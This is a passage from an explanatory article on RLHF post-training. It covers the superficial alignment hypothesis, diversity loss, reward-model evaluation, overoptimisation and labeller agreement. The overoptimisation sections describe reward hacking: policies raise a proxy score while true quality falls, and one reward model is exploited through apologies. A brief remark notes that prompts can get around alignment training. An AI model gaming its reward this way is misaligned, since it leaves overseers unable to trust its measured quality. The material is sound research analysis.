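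Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answers equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

This shows how far supervised fine-tuning can go on little data, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF. LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models, and Zhou's team did not test RLHF directly by adding it to LIMA. People still strictly preferred GPT-4's responses to LIMA's 57% of the time. LIMA was also less consistent in refusing than in formatting its responses. With 13 safety examples in its training data, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

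### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned and untuned models token by token. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing the most likely token. At each position, they gave the untuned model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama-2-7B and its RLHF-trained chat version, the two models' first choices matched at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the untuned model's top three at 92.2%. The results were similar for two other pairs, whose tuned versions had only supervised fine-tuning.

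The tokens that changed were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", along with disclaimers and refusals. Facts changed much less. In one answer about dogs, the untuned model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

Lin's team then gave untuned models a fixed prompt with instructions and as few as three example answers in the style of a helpful assistant. In their evaluation on 1,000 requests, the prompted models matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, the latter of which was trained with RLHF.

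But counting tokens can understate a change. In a 200-token answer, 7% is 14 tokens, and a single "cannot" can turn help into a refusal. The untuned model also had the tuned model's text to follow at every step. The figures show that it can continue a good answer, which is easier than starting one. On its own, it might have just produced more questions.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis rely on different kinds of evidence. Some show that tuning needs few examples, some that it needs to change few parameters, and others that a prompt is enough. Terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague for these findings to settle whether the hypothesis is true. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that even if alignment can be done superficially to some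 extent, this does not show how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

### More than style

Lambert accepts that later training draws on potential already in the pretrained model. He compares this training to the work of a Formula One team, which can start the season with a new chassis and engine and then make the car much faster by improving everything around them. When the Allen Institute for AI updated only the later training of its small open model OLMoE, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

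But Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is the wrong lesson to draw. A few thousand examples can raise scores on chat benchmarks without improving harder abilities. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, by contrast, can lead a pretrained model to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of other reasoning tests. Developers are also using more compute for this stage. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for R1's reinforcement learning, about 5% of the total, and by 2026 a single experiment on scaling up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Lambert expects the view that training only draws out a model's existing potential to hold mainly for lighter recipes.

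Most of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards. Lambert credits preference training with a smaller gain in capability, and argues that style matters a great deal to how useful an answer is. In one example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply is to practise a few times and stop overthinking, while the warmer one is to do a single run-through and choose one or two points for the audience to remember. These replies differ in advice as well as style, though Lambert presents them only as two styles, so a labeller who prefers the second may be rewarding its advice or its style.

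### Making answers likelier or making them possible

Two papers from 2026 try to shift the argument from style to probabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as training that makes already reachable behaviour more reliable, and creation as training that extends what the model can reach. Either can happen under supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, depending largely on where the candidate answers come from. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), draws a similar distinction. In its account, offline preference training usually reshapes what a model can already do. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers often does the same, but stronger guidance can enable reasoning that the model had almost never produced.

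The RLHF objective suggests why it is hard to say whether training brings out an ability or creates one. The objective's best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer that starts at zero therefore stays there, but few answers start at exactly zero. Suppose one has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and scores 1 point above all the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives it 18% of the time. Whether that counts as bringing out an ability or creating one is partly a matter of definition.

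RLHF may never teach a model an answer that it rarely produces, because the reward model can only score answers that the policy produces. If the policy gives an answer once in 100,000 samples on average, that answer has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem when a labeller writes the answer out as an example. Researchers are having the same dispute about training with verifiable rewards. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) frames the question as whether this training expands a model's reasoning or just makes it find good reasoning paths more often.

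### Better on new inputs, with less variety

If RLHF taught only a surface format, it might not help much on unfamiliar tasks. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF with PPO, using the labels from Stiennon's project. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. To test instruction following, they used existing models built in much the same way.

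They then tested the models on less familiar inputs. The summarisers got news articles, and the instruction-following models got requests from other collections, including some with several linked steps. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer. RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, familiar or new. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries but worse on instructions.

A method that is better everywhere will also be better on new inputs, so Kirk's team compared how far each method's win rate fell on them. The fall was about the same for all three methods on news articles, and similar on the easier set of new instructions. RLHF's win rate fell much less than the others' only on the multi-step instructions. So RLHF gave better results on new inputs throughout, but the evidence that it generalizes better comes mostly from one test.

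RLHF's measured advantage also depends on the judge. When Kirk's team compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the references 24% of the time and the supervised model's only 8% of the time. People preferred each model's summaries to the references 30% of the time. The comparison covered just 25 articles, too few to overturn the main result, but GPT-4 may have exaggerated RLHF's advantage.

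To measure variety, the researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared them with one another. They also compared single summaries of different posts. They repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of models, and at 6.7 billion parameters the scores were as follows (higher means more varied):

| | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
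| Meaning, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model gave nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as before. LLaMA's summaries of the same post also became much less varied, and its summaries of different posts became a little less varied. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful change in LLaMA.

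Repetition may do little harm in a summary, since one good version is usually enough. It matters more for stories or brainstorming, which Kirk's team did not test. In their first experiments with the instruction-following models, they found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures were designed for short texts.

### How a small lead becomes a monopoly

Part of the loss follows from the objective. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking a model for a joke about coffee. Suppose the model knows three: a coffee files a police report because it got mugged, an espresso may not solve all your problems but is a good shot, and a sad coffee is a "depresso". The starting shares and scores below are invented, and the last two columns show the best policy under a strong and a weak KL penalty.

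| Joke | Starting share | Score | Share with $\beta = 1$ | Share with $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugged | 50% | 1.0 | 48.5% | 3.0% |
| Espresso | 30% | 1.2 | 35.6% | 97.0% |
| Depresso | 20% | 0.8 | 15.9% | 0.02% |

With $\beta = 1$, the best policy's multipliers, $e^{r/\beta}$, are 2.7, 3.3 and 2.2, so the jokes' probabilities change little. With $\beta = 0.05$, every gap in score counts 20 times as much. The espresso joke's lead of 0.2 over the mugged joke becomes 4, which makes its multiplier $e^4$, or about 55, times as large. Two users who ask for a joke now get the same one 94% of the time, up from 38% at the start.

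Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.2 means that only 55% of people prefer the espresso joke to the mugged one, yet the policy almost never tells the mugged joke. This is expected, because the average score is highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring answer, and only the penalty discourages that.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point in general terms and proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. This gives rare answers a larger reward, so training converges to shares proportional to the original rewards, here 33%, 40% and 27%. Proportional shares make sense when a reward of zero has a definite meaning. But Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and adding 100 to all three would make the shares practically equal.

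Under the formula, jokes with equal scores should keep their relative shares. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how variety can disappear even then. Say the first two jokes are acceptable and earn 1, while the third earns 0. The ideal policy drops the third and keeps the other two. But suppose the network cannot vary its jokes without telling the bad one 1% of the time. A policy that tells only the mugged joke then has a slightly higher reward and a larger penalty. When $\beta$ is below about 0.02, the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty, so the policy that tells only one joke scores better overall.

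A stronger penalty should therefore preserve variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches that conclusion in theory, provided the starting model is reasonably capable. But Kirk and colleagues tried penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that stronger ones made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse. They don't explain why. The formula describes the best possible policy, and real training runs may stop well short of it.

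### A taste for the familiar

The labels themselves can also favour sameness. Zhang and colleagues argue that labellers like typical text, because people tend to find familiar and easily read material more convincing. This would be a shared bias, like a liking for long or flattering answers. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

leaving out a noise term. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained model, whose probability for a text serves as a measure of how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

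To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when they measured typicality with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Going from one standard deviation below average in typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

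In four other data sets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the data set and the model used to measure typicality. This is weaker support because GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the sets, and the comparisons did not control for correctness. The effect was smallest in Stiennon's human-labelled summaries. Even in HelpSteer, typical answers may have been clearer as well as more familiar, so part of the "bias" may be good judgement.

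Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive, which makes likely answers even more likely. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because Zhang's team measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, 0.57 per token corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only about 0.03. If all three jokes are equally good, then with $\beta = 0.05$ their shares go from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 60%, 26% and 14%. With $\beta = 0.01$, they become 87%, 11% and 2%. By this estimate, the bias alone reduces variety only modestly unless the penalty is weak, and the reduction is smaller for longer answers.

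### Whether the variety is gone

Much of the variety lost in tuning seems to be recoverable. Zhang's team asked models for five answers with a probability for each, a prompt they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, and recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. When asked directly to name a US state, models repeatedly gave California or Texas, but when asked for a distribution, Claude 4 Sonnet gave one close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. This fits the view that tuning changes a model's default behavior but leaves much of what it could do before intact.

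The benefit may not come from asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for all the answers to a question worked about as well. With up to 1,000 answers, GPT-4o covered 94.1% of the possibilities when asked only for answers and 92.2% when a similar prompt also asked for probabilities.

A model can lose most of its variety before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning and Instruct in DPO. Reinforcement learning then made Think's answers more varied on most tasks, though on a set of school mathematics problems it reduced Instruct's variety by 37% of the pretrained model's level. A third version went straight from pretraining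 to reinforcement learning and typically kept 94% of the pretrained model's variety. Kirk's team compared RLHF only with a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so their figures don't include any variety lost at that earlier stage.

### Looking inside the network

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after tuning. All the changes above the study's detection threshold were in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, had barely changed. Yet 50 neurons in those layers carried much of the signal to refuse harmful requests. The pretrained model already had a weak version of this signal, about 4 on the study's scale, and tuning raised it to about 16. The researchers conclude that tuning sends more of the signal through neurons that were already there.

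This is some of the most direct evidence that tuning builds on mechanisms the pretrained model already has, but it covers only one kind of behaviour in one model. Many changes that are individually too small to detect could still add up. Comparing a pretrained model with the finished one also can't separate the effects of preference labels and supervised fine-tuning.

Earlier work on DPO found something similar. According to *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO made toxic features harder for a simple classifier to read from a network's early layers, but moved them to later layers instead of erasing them. That may help explain why users can sometimes get around a model's training with a cleverly worded prompt. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning often works through a small number of directions in a network's weights or activations.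 But a small change can still produce new behaviour, so knowing where fine-tuning acts doesn't show how much a model learns from it.

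## What makes a reward model a good guide for training?

A bad reward model can waste an expensive training run, so developers test reward models beforehand. They usually measure accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

A reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of training results. This is partly because of flaws in the accuracy tests. But accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the model's scores are, and it is usually calculated only on answers that existed before training began.

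### High scores on the benchmark

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, covers chat, safety and reasoning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their averages on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the averages sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. For example, an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters beat OffsetBias on RewardBench (93.1 to 89.0) but lost to it on RM-Bench (64.7 to 71.3), which tests whether differences in style mislead a reward model. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so a high score may partly reflect how well that base model or data suits RewardBench.

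A harder benchmark helps identify good reward models, up to a point. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most questions have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 sampled answers, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

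They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Weak reward models gave worse results, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped at all, because they came from a different line of models than the policy. The benchmark was therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models, but not for ranking the rest.

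*R-Align* (2026) describes a starker case, with two reward models that write out their judgements instead of giving only a number. They did about equally well on three benchmarks. When each supplied the rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the rewards rose steadily in both runs. In one run, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while in the other its performance collapsed.

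### The same ranking, a weaker push

Picking the best of several samples depends only on how a reward model ranks them. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B half the time each. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank A first, so they are equally accurate. Now let a single adjustable number $\theta$ set the probability of A, with $p = \sigma(\theta)$. Training changes $\theta$ in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the average score rises with $\theta$:

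$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B\big] = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

With $p = 0.5$, the gradient is $0.25 \times 0.02 = 0.005$ for the first reward model and $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ for the second, which is 40 times as large. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first step, because its gradient is zero until the policy moves.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this argument to language models. Their measure is reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, taken over the answers the policy actually gives. It is 0.0001 for the first reward model above and 0.16 for the second. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

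$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

A variance 1,600 times smaller therefore makes the minimum time about 12 times longer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own score. Besides a small gradient at the start, the proof requires that the gradient not grow quickly during training, and Razin's team show that low variance ensures this too.

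A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still make training very slow if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to say. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward faster if it scores one good answer far above the rest. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. In their view, accuracy still matters because long training against an inaccurate reward model is more likely to end in overoptimisation.

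Variance also depends on the scale of a reward model's scores. In the two-answer example, multiplying the first model's scores by 40 would give it the same gradient as the second. To compare reward models fairly, Razin's team divided each one's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so a reward variance of 0.3 means that roughly 30% of the variance lies between answers to the same prompt. The other 70% lies between prompts and doesn't help the policy improve, because the policy can't choose its prompts.

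### Seven sources of reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with seven sources of reward. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to supply the true reward. Five of the sources were reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences, with varying shares of prompts whose labelled pairs came from the policy itself rather than from other models. The sixth was the true reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which shrinks the differences between scores but preserves every ranking. The seventh was the true reward itself.

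| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened perfect ranker | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The rank correlations in the same analysis could only have come from six data points, so the researchers seem to have left out the run on the true reward.

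The negative figure for accuracy depends heavily on the flattened ranker. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together, so these models can't show which of the two matters. The flattened ranker separates them, but such a reward model would have to be built deliberately. In four further versions of the experiment with a smaller policy, the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41, and the correlation with on-policy accuracy was positive, at 0.05 to 0.42. The combined measure stayed above 0.7 in three of the four. In the fourth, the reward models had very similar variances, so variance could predict little.

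For the first couple of epochs, training on some of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, a result that is harder to attribute to the design. ArmoRM, which supplied the true reward, gives scores that vary mostly between prompts, and the learned models separated the policy's answers to the same prompt more clearly. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

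Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model gives its only high score to an answer that a policy almost never produces, that policy gets almost no gradient, while a policy that produces the answer more often could learn quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can therefore differ from one policy to another. In their experiments with four public reward models and three policies of about 1 billion parameters, a different reward model came first for each policy, though in one case the margin was too small to be meaningful. This may help explain why Malik's team got poor results from reward models of a different lineage.

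The same experiment shows that high variance alone does not make a reward model a good guide. One public reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was also the least accurate, and it came last or next to last on the true reward each time.

### Can rescaling fix it?

GRPO seems to remove the problem. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. In the two-answer example, the advantages are +1 and −1 under both reward models, so the 40-fold difference disappears. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive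 step size.

Rescaling does nothing when every sampled answer gets the same score. As *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes, all the advantages are then zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient. When scores are close but not equal, rescaling enlarges errors along with real differences. Suppose two answers have true qualities of 0.51 and 0.49, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The worse answer then gets the higher score about 39% of the time, and rescaling turns what would have been a small update in the wrong direction into a full-sized one. Errors of this size would practically never reverse the order of two answers with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.1.

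*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this, in which the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

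Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the rewards, and it didn't change their main trends. They also ran GRPO, but only with the public reward models. The flattened ranker would have been a more revealing test, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should almost exactly undo a multiplication by 0.001. Rescaling should help when the scores are close but rank the answers correctly, as in that case, but it can't help when the scores are close because the reward model doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

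### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Razin's work, argues that some errors are harmless and others speed up training. In the paper's simplest setting, training reinforces an answer at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which here is its score minus the policy's average score.

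Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. The policy starts by giving the best answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10%, so its average reward is about −0.82. The push toward an answer is its probability times how far its reward exceeds that average. This is $0.1 \times 1.62$, or 0.162, for the mediocre answer and $0.001 \times 1.82$, or 0.0018, for the best one, which is about 90 times weaker. The policy therefore moves to the mediocre answer first. It can then take a very long time to switch to the best answer, which is now only 0.2 better than average and which the policy almost never gives. In Shang's simulations with these rewards, when the mediocre answer was mistakenly scored at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

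Errors on answers that score below the policy's average are mostly harmless, since training makes those answers rarer anyway. Errors on answers the policy hardly ever gives are mostly harmless too. Shang's team used the first idea to adjust the accuracy measure, so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if the reward model scores all the worse answers below the policy's current average. They tested this measure with 13 reward models and four policies, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. It usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. No known measure reliably identifies the best reward model without a training run.

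### When the score rises and quality falls

Shang's proof that errors on rare answers are harmless covers only a limited amount of training. Longer training can make a rare answer common, as in this example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A policy gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a strange one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature that only the strange answer has, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks a typical pair of answers correctly because the strange one rarely appears, but the strange answer has the highest score, so training makes it more common.

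| | Before training | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the strange answer | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation mostly shifts the policy from the second answer to the first, which improves quality. With stronger optimisation, the policy comes to give mostly the strange answer. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

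Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first detailed measurements of this pattern, using models from the GPT-3 family. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project took the place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves:

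$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain erodes. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty's coefficient. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 samples. With the best of 22,000, $d$ would be 3 and the gold score would drop to 0.75. Gao's team chose this curve's form from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

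Larger proxy models degraded more slowly. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels brought a substantial improvement, but going through the same labels four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Surprisingly, the KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

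Gao and colleagues also asked why the gold score falls at all. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring answers would partly mean choosing answers whose scores were inflated by noise. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would still bring half a point of gold score on average. Such noise would therefore slow the rise in gold score but not reverse it. The researchers mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

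A gold reward model gives cleaner labels than people do, and this set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Later work has nevertheless found the same basic pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that select among finished answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that larger reward models help. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.

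### How far a set of labels can go

Gao's team could not find a simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they find that the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a bell curve and the labels as a way of finding the good ones. Searching through more draws has quickly diminishing returns. The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. By their formula, ten times as many comparisons should allow about 2.3 more units of KL divergence before training risks overoptimisation.

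Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so support for the square root comes more from the theory than from this result. The trend held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. However, they selected and reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, and no people judged the answers.

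If the rule holds for human labels, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about 40%. But the theory assumes that developers choose which pairs to label in advance, without knowing anything about the answers' quality. It doesn't cover labels collected during training for answers the policy has just learned to give.

### Keeping up with the policy

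Overoptimisation differs from ordinary error in a reward model because training changes which errors matter. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation changes the answers, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. The most direct remedy is to keep labelling new answers and retraining the reward model, as Stiennon's team did. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao's curve implies that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score.

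To avoid the cost of new labels, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. After some training, they refit the reward model to the same labelled pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

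If both answers in a pair have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. The researchers then continue training the policy with the corrected reward model, and can repeat the process.

The correction helps even without new information because a reward model generally can't match human preferences everywhere, so how its training data is weighted determines where it fits best. Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model to the starting policy's answers, then uses it to score different answers as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues show that this can lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited labels. In their experiments on Reddit summaries and chatbot answers, the correction beat standard PPO, DPO and two related methods.

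The weights can become extreme, however. If each of an answer's 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 13,800 times as likely, and a few such pairs could dominate the reward model's training. A standard remedy is to raise the weights to a power below 1. A power of 0.1 reduces 13,800 to 2.6, which makes training much more stable but corrects only part of the shift. No weighting can help with a kind of answer that doesn't appear in the labelled pairs.

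Other recent methods try to detect when the reward model's scores are unreliable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to any response containing an apology. The policy's internal activations differed between overoptimised and normal responses, so the researchers feed those activations to the reward model during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how much the reward model's weights would have to change before an answer's score fell from above average to below. If a tiny change is enough, the labels gave the reward model little basis for preferring that answer.

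## How often do labellers agree, and what does their disagreement mean?

A reward model can learn only what its preference labels contain, however carefully a developer reweights or refreshes them. Developers usually check the labels by measuring the agreement rate, which is how often two people choose the same answer from a pair. Random guessing would give 50%. In the projects that shaped RLHF, the rate was between about 63% and 77%, so people disagreed on about 23% to 37% of pairs.

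Researchers explain this disagreement in three ways. Labellers may have made mistakes, which average out over many labels. They may want different things. Or some may have had no settled preference and answered because the task required an answer. Collecting more labels would fix the mistakes, but it would not settle whose wishes a model should follow, or reveal a preference where labellers had none.

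### The agreement rates

To measure agreement, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers some comparisons from a shared pool, and left out cases where either labeller was indifferent. Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement rates for InstructGPT's contractors and for a second group who had produced no training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's early chatbot project, Bai, Jones and colleagues compared crowdworkers with the company's researchers. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, give agreement figures for newer models' answers.

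| Project | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | 72% |
| | A labeller and a researcher | 77% ± 2 |
| | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labellers | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| | Two labellers from the second group | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker and a researcher | about 63% |
| *HREF* | One labeller and the others on the same pair | 67.0% |
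| *RMB* | Labellers judging helpfulness | 70% |
| | Labellers judging harmlessness | 86% |

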